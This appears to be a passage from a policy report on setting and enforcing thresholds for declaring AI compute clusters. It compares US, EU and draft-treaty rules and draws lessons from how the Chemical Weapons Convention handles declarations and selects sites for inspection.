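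The lowest threshold is in a draft treaty from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities, which their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, regards as a threat to human survival. The treaty would cover any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Owners could keep such groups only in facilities that the treaty's inspectors monitor, so the duty goes far beyond reporting.

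The table converts each threshold into H100s and shows how long a cluster of that size, running at full speed, would take to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. That is the amount of training compute at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Real training runs take two or three times as long.

| Rule | Threshold as written | In H100s | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
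| US proposal, 2024 | 10²⁰ operations per second | about 101,000 | 1.2 days |
| Barragán and Beyer bill, 2026 | 50 MW | up to 39,200 | 3 days |
| Durbin bill, 2026 | 25 MW peak demand | up to 19,600 | 6 days |
| Sanders moratorium bill, 2026 | 20 MW and dense racks or liquid cooling | up to 15,700 | 7.5 days |
| EU energy reporting | 500 kW of IT power | about 390 | 300 days |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB of memory | 16 | 20 years |

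The figures for the American bills are upper limits, because a data centre's total power demand also includes cooling. The smallest is 40 times the European figure. A private cluster of 1,000 H100s would fall under the EU's duty and the draft treaty, but below the power thresholds in the American bills.

Electrical power is easy to measure because the utility meters it, but it only roughly indicates what chips a site has. In the EU, a bank with 500 kilowatts of ordinary servers must report, while a laboratory with 320 H100s, drawing about 408 kilowatts, need not. Computing power is a better measure if the rule defines it exactly. The BIS proposal counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but it does not specify the number format. Chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so 10²⁰ operations per second could mean 101,000 H100s at 16 bits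 or about 50,500 at 8 bits.

Scher and colleagues avoid this by multiplying a chip's speed by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. For an H100 that is 989 trillion operations per second times 16, or 15,824 trillion, and the result is the same at 8 bits. Their limit on memory can be stricter than their limit on speed. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so ten H200s exceed the 1,280-gigabyte limit but are only as fast as ten H100s.

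### Working back from a training run

A drafter who knows what size of training run matters can divide that size by the longest time an owner would plausibly spend on the run. The result is the cluster speed to use as the threshold. Over 180 days at full speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 6,500 H100s, a run of 10²⁵ needs 650, and a run of 10²⁴ needs 65. Real jobs would need more chips, so these figures are cautious.

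By this test, the American cluster threshold was high. A cluster at the threshold could finish a reportable run of 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days, and one with 10,000 H100s could finish it in 117 days without its owner having to report the cluster. The owner would still have had to report the run, but a run is harder to check than chips, which can be counted, so the authority would have depended much more on the owner's word.

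Scher and colleagues used a similar calculation to set their threshold at 16 H100s. Their draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²². Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so nobody could easily carry out a banned run on unmonitored chips. They also wanted a threshold that private individuals would not exceed by accident, and 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. They describe their figures as best guesses that need more study.

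A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents seems too low for a rule that only requires reports. It would make sense if the authority had to account for nearly every chip, as in a worldwide ban. A national authority interested in runs of 10²⁵ FLOP could start at around 400 to 650 H100-equivalents, close to where the EU's energy rule already starts. At most about 9,000 to 14,500 private clusters worldwide would meet a threshold in that range, and the true number is probably well below that.

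### One firm under each rule

Suppose a drug company owns 1,000 H100s, with 600 on its premises and 400 in a data hall it shares with other tenants. For three months of the year it also rents 2,000 from a hyperscaler. At its peak it can use 3,000 chips, a third of which it owns.

| Rule | 600 on the premises | 400 in a shared hall | 2,000 rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal, 2024 | no report | no report | no report from the company |
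| EU energy reporting | the company reports | the hall's operator reports | the cloud firm reports |
| Draft treaty | covered, at 38 times the limit | covered, at 25 times the limit | covered, at 125 times the limit |

Under the American proposal, the company has nothing to report. Its 3,000 chips together reach 3% of the cluster threshold. The 2,000 rented chips, running at full capacity for 90 days, would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 15% of the threshold for a training run. The cloud firm might have to report the cluster that contains the rented chips, but it would do so regardless of who the customer was.

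In the EU, the machines on the premises draw up to 765 kilowatts, so the company must file a report. The 400 machines in the hall draw up to 510 kilowatts, and the hall operator reports their consumption together with that of its other tenants. The rented chips would appear in the cloud firm's figures for its own building. All the machines are in somebody's report, but no report shows that one company was using all three groups.

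The draft treaty covers each group on its own. The company's machine room would have to become a monitored facility, or the chips would have to move to one. The company would need approval for any training run on the rented chips longer than about an hour and a half at full speed, and a run would reach the ban in just under six days.

The Sanders moratorium bill is harder to apply. The company is far below the bill's 20-megawatt threshold, but the bill also covers equipment of any power demand that serves to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. An owner of 600 chips could not tell from the text whether the bill applies to it. A rule that thousands of small organisations have to apply to themselves needs a numerical threshold.

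### Chip, cluster, site or owner

Between these extremes, what the drug company must declare depends on what the rule counts. With a threshold of 800 H100s, if the rule counts by site, the company declares nothing, because its sites have 600 and 400. If it counts by owner, the company declares 1,000. If it counts everything the company can use, the total is 3,000 for three months of the year and 1,000 for the other nine, an average of 1,500.

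Counting by cluster comes closest to what a regulator cares about, which is whether the chips can work together on one large job. But the count then depends on how the machines are connected. If a 100-gigabit line joins the company's premises to the hall, the draft treaty treats the 1,000 chips as one cluster, because it counts machines as separate only up to 25 gigabits per second. The BIS proposal would have counted them separately, and so would the Romney bill, which required the machines to be in one place. Owners also change their networks more often than their buildings, so a declaration by cluster would go out of date sooner.

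Registering every AI chip from the factory onwards would avoid these questions, because the authority could add up the entries in any way it liked. But the rule would then cover every owner, including a clinic with two chips, and the register would need an update at each resale.

The chemical treaty counts production by site, which it defines as a group of plants in one place "under one operational control", with shared services such as offices, workshops and laboratories. UK government guidance adds together all the output within a site. A plant that makes 25 tonnes of a fluorine compound falls below the 30-tonne limit, but its output still counts towards the site's 200-tonne limit. The treaty does not combine output from different sites, so a company with two factories at separate sites, each making 150 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals, declares neither. That may be acceptable for factories,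 because two half-size reactors cannot be combined over a network. The gap is more serious for clusters because operators can split AI work among sites that each stay below a threshold, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*.

Counting chips by owner closes part of that gap, and a drafter could adapt wording from the Sanders moratorium bill. The bill counts the equipment an entity owns or operates together with that of any entity that "controls, is controlled by, or is under the common control of" it. Under that wording, a group with four subsidiaries that each own 300 H100s would be counted as having 1,200. However, the bill combines equipment only across adjoining or otherwise connected sites, and a cluster rule would have to drop that condition to cover the drug company's hall across town.

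Regulators need to decide separately how to treat universities. Twelve laboratories with 32 chips each have 384 in total, but each may have bought its machines with a separate grant and run them without telling the others. Because the university is one legal owner, a rule based on common control would require its central administration to declare all the chips, and the administration might first have to find out what the laboratories have.

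Shared halls are simpler if the rule defines a site by who controls the machines, not by the building they are in. The British chemical guidance treats a warehouse inside a plant's fence as off-site if a third party owns it and the plant's owner does not control it. By the same reasoning, the drug company's racks in the hall are a separate site, even though they are in the landlord's building. The landlord would declare only the machines it operates, though it could also help by supplying a list of its tenants.

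Rented chips could be counted twice. If the cloud firm and the drug company both declare the 2,000 chips, the register shows 4,000, and the authority can no longer compare its total with chip sales. The owner should therefore declare the chips, and the customer should list rented capacity separately. A yearly snapshot on 31 December would also miss a rental from March to May. Under Schedule 2 of the treaty, a site must declare if it passed the threshold in any of the previous three years or expects to in the next one. A cluster rule could likewise look beyond a single date and require each organisation to declare the largest number of chips it had at its disposal at any time in the year.

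For private and hybrid clusters, the duty to declare should probably depend on the owner's total compute under common control. The declaration should then list each site separately, because inspectors visit individual sites.

### A threshold that ages

The chemical quantities have stayed the same since 1997. The OPCW notes that states first amended the lists of chemicals in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect. The number of sites above the thresholds also changes slowly. *Declarations*, from India's national authority (NACWC), shows 509 declared OCPFs in 2009 and 602 in 2023, a rise of 18% in 14 years. At the latest growth rate, the world's AI computing power grows by that much in about two months.

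A fixed cluster threshold therefore covers more owners every year. If computing power kept growing 2.6 times a year, it would be almost 18 times as large after three years, and a threshold of 400 H100-equivalents would have to rise to about 7,000 to cover the same share of it. But progress in software is a reason to lower the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months, which is a factor of 16 over three years. After those three years, the threshold would have to fall to 25 H100-equivalents to cover every cluster that could train a model as capable as 400 H100s can train today.

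No single threshold can satisfy both aims, so the drafter has to decide what the rule is for. If it is meant to monitor the most capable systems, the threshold should rise with the frontier. The article's reason is that whatever the leading developers learn about a new danger gives others time to prepare before smaller developers reach the same point. If the rule is meant to track everyone able to train a model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold should fall. The number of declarations would then grow very fast, and after a few years the authority would be requiring them for single servers.

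Several drafts include a way to change the threshold. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the head of the technical body could change the cluster size at once if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto. The Romney bill told the Commerce Secretary to recommend changes at least every two years, but only to the definition of a frontier model, so the data-centre figure would have stayed at 10²⁰ until Congress acted. A rule could instead use a formula, such as 1% of the leading system, the cut-off Pilz and colleagues used. This would keep the workload steady, but a hospital cannot be expected to know the size of the world's largest cluster, so the authority would have to publish the resulting threshold each year, well before declarations are due.

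Raising the threshold also removes owners from the register, and the authority then has the same difficulty the OPCW has with plants that disappear from its list. A short confirmation from each departing owner, like the quarterly ones in the BIS proposal but perhaps filed only once, would let the authority distinguish owners who left because of the new threshold from those who stopped filing.

The declaration and inspection thresholds can change separately. A government could hold the declaration threshold at a few hundred H100-equivalents for several years, and accept that it will receive more forms, while raising the inspection threshold every year so that its staff can make all the required visits.

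## Getting owners to file correct declarations

A reporting threshold has no effect on owners who have never heard of it. After setting the threshold, the drafters of a reporting rule must decide who files, how often, what goes on the form, who may see the answers, and what happens to those who don't file. Two existing schemes offer evidence on these choices. Governments have filed declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) since 1997, and data centres in the EU have had to report their energy and water use since 2024.

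### Two filing records

The EU scheme is the closer test for clusters. Operators that meet its 500-kilowatt threshold had to file their first reports by 15 September 2024 and then by 15 May each year, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*. The median reporting site had 1,287 kilowatts, roughly what 1,000 H100s draw, so the scheme covers many sites about the size of a typical private cluster.

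*Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a consultants' report for the European Commission, found that 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres had filed by 20 June 2025, nine months after the deadline.

| Country | Estimated data centres | Filed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
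| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia | 173 | 0 | 0% |
| Whole EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

The 35% is not a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 2,199 sites are above 500 kilowatts and so had to file. Of the 770 that filed, 608 were above that size, so if half of all the sites had a duty to file, the true rate would be about 55%. The consultants took their estimate of the number of sites mainly from Data Center Map, an online directory in which operators list themselves. A directory of halls for rent is unlikely to include companies' own machine rooms, which house many private clusters. Those rooms may be missing from both the estimate and the filings, which would make the true rate lower.

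Some of the gaps came from governments. Germany and the Netherlands sent data late, Ireland had trouble setting up a system to collect it, and no country could say how many data centres it had. Operators also filed late or ran into technical faults, especially when uploading data for many sites at once. The consultants contacted associations and authorities in the countries with few or no filings and received one reply.

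Outside Germany, only a quarter of the estimated sites filed. Germany had passed its own energy-efficiency law in November 2023 with a lower threshold of 300 kilowatts, and 57 of its filers were below the EU's 500. The national law and register probably explain much of Germany's lead. That lead may be smaller, because the consultants also cite a count of 529 German data centres, which would lower the country's filing rate to 63%.

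The CWC's record looks much better. In 2024, 76 of the 102 states that filed declarations of past activities did so on time, and the OPCW received updates on 99.5% of the declarable ordinary chemical plants (OCPFs). The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) has newer figures.

| Declaration | Deadline | States that filed | On time |
|---|---|---|---|
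| Past activities in 2023 | March 2024 | 102 | 76 |
| Past activities in 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 101 | 76 |
| Past activities in 2025 | 31 March 2026 | late filings still to come | 72 |
| Forecasts for 2026, Schedule 1 | 2 October 2025 | 24 | 21 |
| Forecasts for 2026, Schedules 2 and 3 | 1 November 2025 | 41 | 39 |

Most late states eventually file. Of the 25 that missed the March 2025 deadline, 12 filed within a month. Belgium filed a day late, and Kuwait took a year.

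The OPCW's 99.5% is less impressive than it looks because it covers only plants that some government has already declared. By that measure, the EU's register would have started at 100%. The EU's figure is a rough guess at the share of sites missing from its register, while the OPCW's is the exact share of known sites that sent in fresh data. An authority for clusters should publish both kinds of figure.

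OPCW inspections give some idea of how accurate declarations are. In 108 of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, though none left an uncertainty on record. Three OCPFs turned out not to be subject to inspection, because of errors in their declarations. An OCPF inspection took about eight inspector-days on average, so those three visits took around 25. The plants the OPCW visits are not a random sample, but after 27 years of practice more than half of the declarations it checked were still incomplete. A new register of clusters, filled in by people new to the form, would probably do worse at first.

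### Who should file

An owner has the invoices for its chips and usually knows where the chips are. Owners who run their own machines also seem able to file. The European Commission's consultants found that at least 95 of an estimated 158 German enterprise data centres, which companies run for their own services, had reported (60%). The real share may be higher, because the consultants' breakdown by type leaves out 105 of the German filers.

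Correct declarations are harder to get for shared halls, where tenants own the servers but the EU makes the landlord report as the data centre's operator. Before the first deadline, DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a trade association for the digital industry, argued that landlords should at first report only data within their control, with tenants' data to follow by 2026. The rules did phase in data on IT equipment, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data-centre operators' association (EUDCA). Uptime Institute (2025), a technical organisation with about 100 members, still reported that making landlords collect tenants' data had proved unworkable. The Commission's consultants add that many landlords cannot see how their tenants' servers perform, and that contracts often forbid them to pass on what they do know.

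Landlords do have some of the data, however. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* quotes Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, one of the three firms behind the Commission's study, as saying that the difficulty is mainly with data about the servers, and that electricity and water figures are easier to get. A cluster rule could therefore require landlords to report only each tenant's name and contracted power. A tenant with 500 kilowatts could power about 390 H100s, which is enough reason for the authority to write to it. The law would have to override confidentiality clauses for those two facts.

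Chip sellers can supply a similar list. Under the chemical rules, India's national authority, NACWC, already requires exporters and importers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals to file even if they have no plant. A chip seller knows who bought how many chips and when, but loses track once the buyer resells them or moves them to another site. Its list would therefore help find owners but be a poor count of the chips they have now.

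The duty to declare the total should stay with the owner. If landlords and sellers shared that duty, each could assume that another party had filed, and the authority would count the same chips several times. The authority should use landlords' and sellers' lists only to check the owners' declarations.

### What to put on the form

Filers are more likely to give valid answers when they can copy them from a document than when they have to measure. In the EU's first reporting round, every data centre gave a valid year of opening and 98.8% gave a valid floor area, but only 73.2% gave a valid temperature for their waste heat and 78.1% a valid figure for energy from back-up generators. The European Commission's draft *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), published in March, would drop some indicators that parts of the industry found hard to report, such as data traffic.

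Mistakes with units also cause errors. The average installed power in the EU filings was 17,075 kilowatts, 13 times the median, but average energy use over the year was equivalent to a constant draw of only about 2,300 kilowatts. The consultants suspect outliers and misread units. An operator who enters watts instead of kilowatts makes its site look a thousand times too big, and a few such mistakes can distort a national total. The consultants judged 76.8% of the filers' data reliable. Hinterholzer mentions sites whose servers supposedly used more electricity than the whole building, though about 99% of filings passed that check.

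A cluster form should ask for chip models and quantities, which the authority can convert to H100-equivalents. Asking owners for computing power in FLOP/s would invite worse mistakes, because the answer depends on the number format and runs to 18 or more digits.

| Item on the form | Where the owner finds it | Who else has it |
|---|---|---|
| Models and numbers of chips at each site | purchase invoices | the seller |
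| Address of each site | lease or own records | the landlord, the electricity supplier |
| Date the owner first passed the threshold | delivery and installation records | the seller, in part |
| Speed of the links between machines and between sites | network plans | the installer, the telecoms company |
| Largest number of chips rented at any time in the year, and from whom | cloud bills | the cloud provider |

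Each answer in the right-hand column gives the authority a way to catch errors without a site visit. A university that declares 40 chips when a seller has reported 400 has probably made a mistake, and a phone call may resolve it. The authority can also build checks into the online form. Hinterholzer recommends that a system flag impossible entries immediately, and the Commission's consultants are designing such warnings for the EU's database.

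### How often to file

The CWC's filing requirements vary with risk. Before each year begins, governments must file forecasts at least 90 days ahead for Schedule 1 chemicals and at least 60 days ahead for Schedules 2 and 3. If a Schedule 2 or 3 plant later plans an activity that was not in the forecast, its government must declare the activity at least five days before it starts. Governments file no forecasts for OCPFs, only a yearly update due at the end of March.

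With only a yearly update, an owner who switched on 1,000 chips in January 2027 would not have to report them until the end of March 2028, almost 15 months later. At the latest growth rate, the world's AI computing power would more than triple in that time. Quarterly filing, as the United States proposed in 2024, would shorten the wait, but most filings would repeat the previous one.

A better arrangement might follow the CWC's notice of changes. An owner would file once a year, and within about a month of first passing the threshold or of increasing its number of chips by, say, 50%. A hospital that bought one cluster and kept it for five years would send one notice and five short annual updates.

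### Keeping the answers secret

A thief or a foreign intelligence service could use a register of clusters to find the chips, and competitors could use it to see how much a company is investing. Some owners also have reason to fear their own or another government, as the Chinese withdrawal from the Top500 ranking showed.

The British authority sends firms' declarations to the OPCW in The Hague through the Secure Information Exchange, an online channel that had 126 active users from 66 states by the end of 2024. The OPCW publishes mostly totals. It withholds the name of one country that once had chemical weapons, at that country's request.

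The EU also promised to publish only aggregates, but journalists and the Commission itself want more disclosed. Journalists working on Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) asked all 27 member states for the full data and the Commission for a sample. They accuse the Commission of stonewalling and have taken the matter to the committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. The draft regulation of March 2026 would amend the confidentiality clause so that each data centre can carry a public energy label. The Commission proposed the rating scheme on 21 September 2026, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

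There are good arguments for publishing data on a data centre's energy and water use, which affects its neighbours. But operators who filed in 2024 did so under different terms, and some of their answers may now appear on a label. For clusters, the law should specify the public fields before anyone files and limit them to the number of declared clusters in the country and their total computing power.

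Even totals can reveal an individual owner's figures in small countries. Luxembourg had two filers in the EU's first round. If the authority published their combined figure, each could subtract its own and learn the other's. Statistical offices usually suppress totals based on very few respondents, and a register of clusters would need the same rule.

### Joining cloud reports to the owner's own

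Cloud providers can use their billing records to confirm the rented capacity that the owner of a hybrid cluster declares. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud firms verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models. The rule would not have covered domestic customers, so cloud firms would not have had to report an American drug company's rented chips.

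Under a rule that included domestic customers, each provider could send the authority a yearly list of customers who had rented more than a set number of chips at any one time, with the peak number, the dates and the customer's company registration number. The authority would use the registration number to match the list against the register. For example, suppose the drug company with 1,000 H100s of its own rents another 2,000 from March to May. The cloud firm's list and the drug company's form should both show 2,000 rented chips for those months. If the cloud firm lists a customer who has filed nothing, the authority can ask whether that customer also owns machines.

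Matching fails in several situations. A subsidiary may rent under its own registration number, so the authority needs to know which companies belong to the same group. If a customer rents through a reseller, the cloud firm reports the reseller instead of the user. A foreign provider may be outside the authority's jurisdiction. Customers can also split their rentals between providers. If providers report customers from 400 chips upwards, a company can rent 333 chips from each of six providers, about 2,000 in total, without any of them reporting it. Lowering the reporting threshold would help and would cost providers little, since the data come from billing systems, but it would also put many more customers' names in a government file.

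The cloud firm's records don't cover the machines on the drug company's own premises. Over the whole year, the company's own chips provide 365,000 chip-days and the rented ones 180,000, so the cloud firm's report covers only a third of the company's capacity. If the company declared 700 of its own chips instead of 1,000, the cloud records would still match its declaration. To check declarations about private premises, the authority has to rely on information from sellers, landlords and electricity suppliers.

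### Owners who do not know they must file

Most private owners who fail to declare their clusters will probably fail because nobody told them they had to. A hospital's IT department, for example, does not check the official journal for AI rules. National authorities under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) have had the same problem with small chemical users for decades.

The British chemical weapons authority collects declarations from far more organisations than those above the treaty's thresholds. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) lists 80 filings for 2024 above the thresholds, 69 of them for unlisted organic chemicals. Another 257 came from organisations with smaller quantities of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, for which the UK sets no minimum. The authority therefore already has a firm's address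 if it later expands past a threshold. The 1996 Act also allows the government to make regulations requiring people with certain kinds of information to identify themselves, so the authority does not have to find them all first.

In Britain, the number of organisations reporting small quantities of chemicals rose from 193 in 2010 to 289 in 2012. Chemical use is unlikely to have grown by half in two years, so the authority had probably changed how it searched for organisations or counted them. Dozens of organisations may have been reporting for the first time.

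India's figures raise the same question on a larger scale. It declared 360 OCPFs for 2007, 445 for 2008, 509 for 2009 and 532 for 2010. Growth then slowed sharply, and the number reached 602 in 2023. This pattern would fit officials spending three years finding plants that already existed, but it could also come from a building boom, existing plants growing past 200 tonnes, or a change in how officials counted sites.

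The number of declared plants depends on how many plants exist and what share of them file. If India had 400 qualifying plants in 2007 and 591 in 2010, then 90% filed in both years and the whole rise came from new plants. If it had 591 in both years, the share that filed rose from 61% to 90%, and officials had missed 231 plants in 2007. Both cases produce the same declared totals, about 360 in 2007 and 532 in 2010. The totals also don't show how many plants were still missing in 2023. A long plateau could mean that officials had found nearly every plant or that they had stopped looking.

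If the form also asked new filers when they first passed the threshold, the authority could tell new clusters from old ones it had missed. An owner who registers in 2029 and reports having passed the threshold in 2028 is probably late. If many owners report dates three or four years earlier, the authority's outreach is failing, and others like them are probably still unregistered. Owners will answer honestly only if admitting that they registered late does not lead to a fine, which is a reason to offer an amnesty in the first years.

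For clusters, the cheapest outreach would go through organisations that already deal with the owners. Sellers could include a notice with every delivery of more than a certain number of AI servers. Agencies that fund university equipment could mention the duty to file in the grant letter, which would reach laboratories that a central administration may not know about. The European Commission offers data-centre operators a user manual, a guide for filers, answers to common questions and a list of national contact points, but these help only operators who already know they have to file.

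### Owners who do not file

The OPCW cannot fine a state for filing late. It publishes the names of states that have filed, with dates, and asks those that expect difficulties to say so early. Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore did so before the March 2026 deadline. If about as many states file declarations for 2025 as for 2024, nearly 30 missed that deadline, most of them without warning.

Companies are easier to compel. British firms commit an offence if they ignore the chemical authority's request for information. In the EU, though, much depends on the national government. The EUDCA reminded its members that operators had to report by September 2024 even if their country had not yet put the directive into national law. But national law sets the penalties under EU directives, and no usable reports arrived from six countries.

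The same fine affects large and small owners very differently. The $20,000 a day in Senator Durbin's data-centre bill comes to $7.3 million a year, which at 2025 prices is about 1% of the cost of the chips in a 25-megawatt site, the smallest the bill covers, but more than half the cost of a cluster of 400 H100s. Most small owners who fail to declare will have missed the rule by accident, so a sensible sequence for them would be a letter, a second letter with a deadline, and then a fine in proportion to the number of undeclared chips. False declarations should carry larger fines than missing ones, because otherwise an owner with something to hide would do better to file a wrong number than none.

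Regulators also have to follow proper procedure when they impose a reporting rule. In early 2024 the US Energy Information Administration used emergency powers to order cryptocurrency miners, who also run specialised computers at many scattered sites, to report their electricity use. An industry group and a mining company sued over the lack of notice. Within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

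Owners are also more likely to file if they benefit from it. The EU plans to give energy labels only to data centres that report, and its draft rules let smaller sites report voluntarily to get one. The first labels should appear in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). A hospital has little use for a label on its cluster. It would have more reason to register if sellers asked for a registration number before delivering a large order, or if public funders required one before paying for an upgrade. Unregistered owners would then have to deal with the rule when they next needed chips.

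## Choosing which declared sites to inspect

A small inspectorate can't visit even a few hundred registered clusters in a year, so the authority has to choose among them. The OPCW has the same problem with ordinary chemical plants (OCPFs). It made 137 visits among 4,441 plants in 2024, and at that rate each plant would be visited once every 32 years on average. The OPCW picks plants by a weighted lottery that could select any of them but favors the more relevant ones.

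The CWC requires the choice to be random. Sengupta and Hassan's *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* quotes the three factors that the treaty allows the OPCW to weigh: a fair spread of visits among countries, what the OPCW knows about each site, and proposals from member states. Governments never agreed on how to use the third, though the United States and Switzerland proposed in 2004 that states award points to plants they wanted inspected. The OPCW therefore uses only the first two, in a method it still describes as interim. The Director-General, who heads the OPCW, published the current version in *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011), and it took effect in January 2012.

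### Scoring a plant

Each OCPF has a relevance score, called A15, which the OPCW calculates from what governments have already declared:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

| Factor | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of plants on the site that make unlisted organic chemicals | the number itself |
| M | Yearly production | 1 from 200 to 1,000 tonnes; 3 from 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 above that |
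| G | Main product group | 1, 3 or 7 |
| P | Whether any plant makes an unlisted chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 7 if yes, 1 if no |
| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if there was none in the past ten years; otherwise the number of years since, divided by ten |

The product groups are codes from an international trade classification. Pesticides and medicines score 7, plastics score 3, and soap, paint and fertiliser score 1. The OPCW wrote the first version of the formula in 2000. After a decade of visits, it raised or lowered the scores of some product groups to better match what inspectors had found.

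The largest plants have lower values of M than mid-sized ones. A plausible reason is that a plant making tens of thousands of tonnes usually runs one process around the clock in equipment built for it. A plant making a few thousand tonnes is more likely to switch between products in general-purpose reactors, which would suit someone who wanted to make a weapon.

Suppose a site has four plants and an output of 5,000 tonnes a year. It makes a phosphorus compound, belongs to the top product group and has never been inspected. Four to the power of 1.5 is 8, so the site scores 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1 = 1,176. A site with a single plant that makes 500 tonnes a year of something in the lowest product group, with no phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, scores 1. If the first site raised its output above 10,000 tonnes, its score would fall to 392. If its size were unchanged but inspectors had visited three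 years earlier, it would score 353.

The score measures what a site might be able to make. It contains no information about whether anyone suspects the owner.

### From the score to the draw

The OPCW first puts the plants that inspectors have already visited in a separate pool, pool D. It ranks each country's remaining plants by score and divides them into thirds. The top thirds from all countries form pool A, the middle thirds pool B and the bottom thirds pool C. Plants in the same country with the same score stay in the same pool.

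The OPCW sets aside some visits for pool D, then divides the rest among plants in the other pools, with 85% going to pool A, 10% to pool B and 5% to pool C. Since these three pools start out about equal in size, a plant in pool A is on average about 17 times as likely to be visited as one in pool C. The OPCW sorts the plants into pools again every year, so a plant can move from pool B to pool A once inspectors have visited some of the plants ranked above it.

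The share for repeat visits was 5% until 2011 and had risen to 20% by 2015, according to *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015), a set of slides for diplomats. The 2015 plan had 169 visits to OCPFs, of which 34 were repeats. The other 135 were for new plants, which works out at about 115 from pool A, 13 or 14 from pool B and 7 from pool C.

Within each pool, half of the draw depends on a plant's country and half on its score. For the country half, each country receives 1 + √n/2 points, where n is the number of its plants in the pool. Each country gets a share of this half in proportion to its points, and its plants divide that share equally. The table gives the points for three imaginary countries.

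| Plants in the pool | Country points | Points per plant | Chance of one plant, compared with the largest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 21 | 0.013 | 1 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.06 | 4.6 |
| 25 | 3.5 | 0.14 | 10.7 |

The largest country has 64 times as many plants as the smallest but only six times as many points, so under this half of the formula a plant in the smallest country is about eleven times as likely to be selected as one in the largest. No real country has 1,600 plants in one pool, but in 2022 the largest number any country had in a pool was about 350. A plant in that country had about one twenty-first the chance of a plant in a country with three.

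For the second half, the OPCW adds up the scores of a country's plants in the pool and gives the country 1 + √(total score)/2 points. It then divides the country's share among those plants in proportion to their scores. A plant's final chance in each draw is the average of the two halves.

Suppose a pool contains only two countries, one with 100 plants and one with 25, and every plant scores 50. The larger country has 63% of the country points and 66% of the score points, so about 65% of draws select it, although it has 80% of the plants. Within a single country, a high score makes a large difference. If one of the larger country's plants scores 1,176, its chance in each draw rises from 0.65% to 6.9%, while the country's other plants each have about a 0.6% chance.

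The treaty also limits how many inspections a country must accept each year. Its Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs together receive at most three inspections plus 5% of the number of such sites it has declared, up to a maximum of 20. No site receives more than two a year. A country with 25 sites can have four inspections, one with 100 can have eight, and one with 340 or more can have 20. When the lottery picks more sites in a country than its limit allows, the OPCW gives the extra inspections to sites in other countries.

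Before the draw, staff check the declarations, run several simulations, correct errors and freeze the data. The Director-General then runs the program that makes the official selection. The result depends on governments filing correctly and on time. The OPCW warned that a late declaration could leave a site out of the draw, which gives an owner with something to hide a reason to file late. A cluster authority could remove that incentive by keeping late filers in the draw using their last declaration.

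### Why a square root

The country points are a compromise between two simpler rules. From 2002 to 2007 the OPCW first drew a country, with equal chances for all, and then a plant within it, so a country with one plant was as likely to be chosen as a country with a thousand. Drawing from a single list of all plants would instead have sent most inspectors to a few large countries.

To choose between such rules objectively, Sengupta and Hassan asked which one would maximise the expected number of countries where inspectors detect at least one violation. They assumed that every visit had the same small chance of detecting one. They counted countries because, they argued, one violation would justify closer inspection of the whole country. On data for 77 countries, the rule of 1 + √n/2 came within about 2% of the best possible result in all six cases they tried. Their best rule stopped adding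 points at 340 sites, because the ceiling of 20 visits makes further points useless.

That supports the formula well in a treaty, where governments answer for what happens on their territory, but it has little bearing on a national register of clusters. A national authority wants to know how many owners have filed false declarations, so a second false declaration in the same country matters as much to it as the first.

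### What the lottery has achieved

In its annual reports on how well the method works, the OPCW counts a plant as highly relevant if its A15 score is 100 or more. Such plants made up 22% of all inspectable OCPFs in 2022 and received 40% of the planned visits, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023). They had received 37% the year before, according to the 2022 report. The figures for 2022 describe a full plan of 162 visits, although that year's budget covered only 110. A high-scoring plant was about 2.4 times as likely as any other to be on the list. With 162 visits a year and about 4,400 plants, that means one visit every 15 years for high-scoring plants and one every 35 years for the rest.

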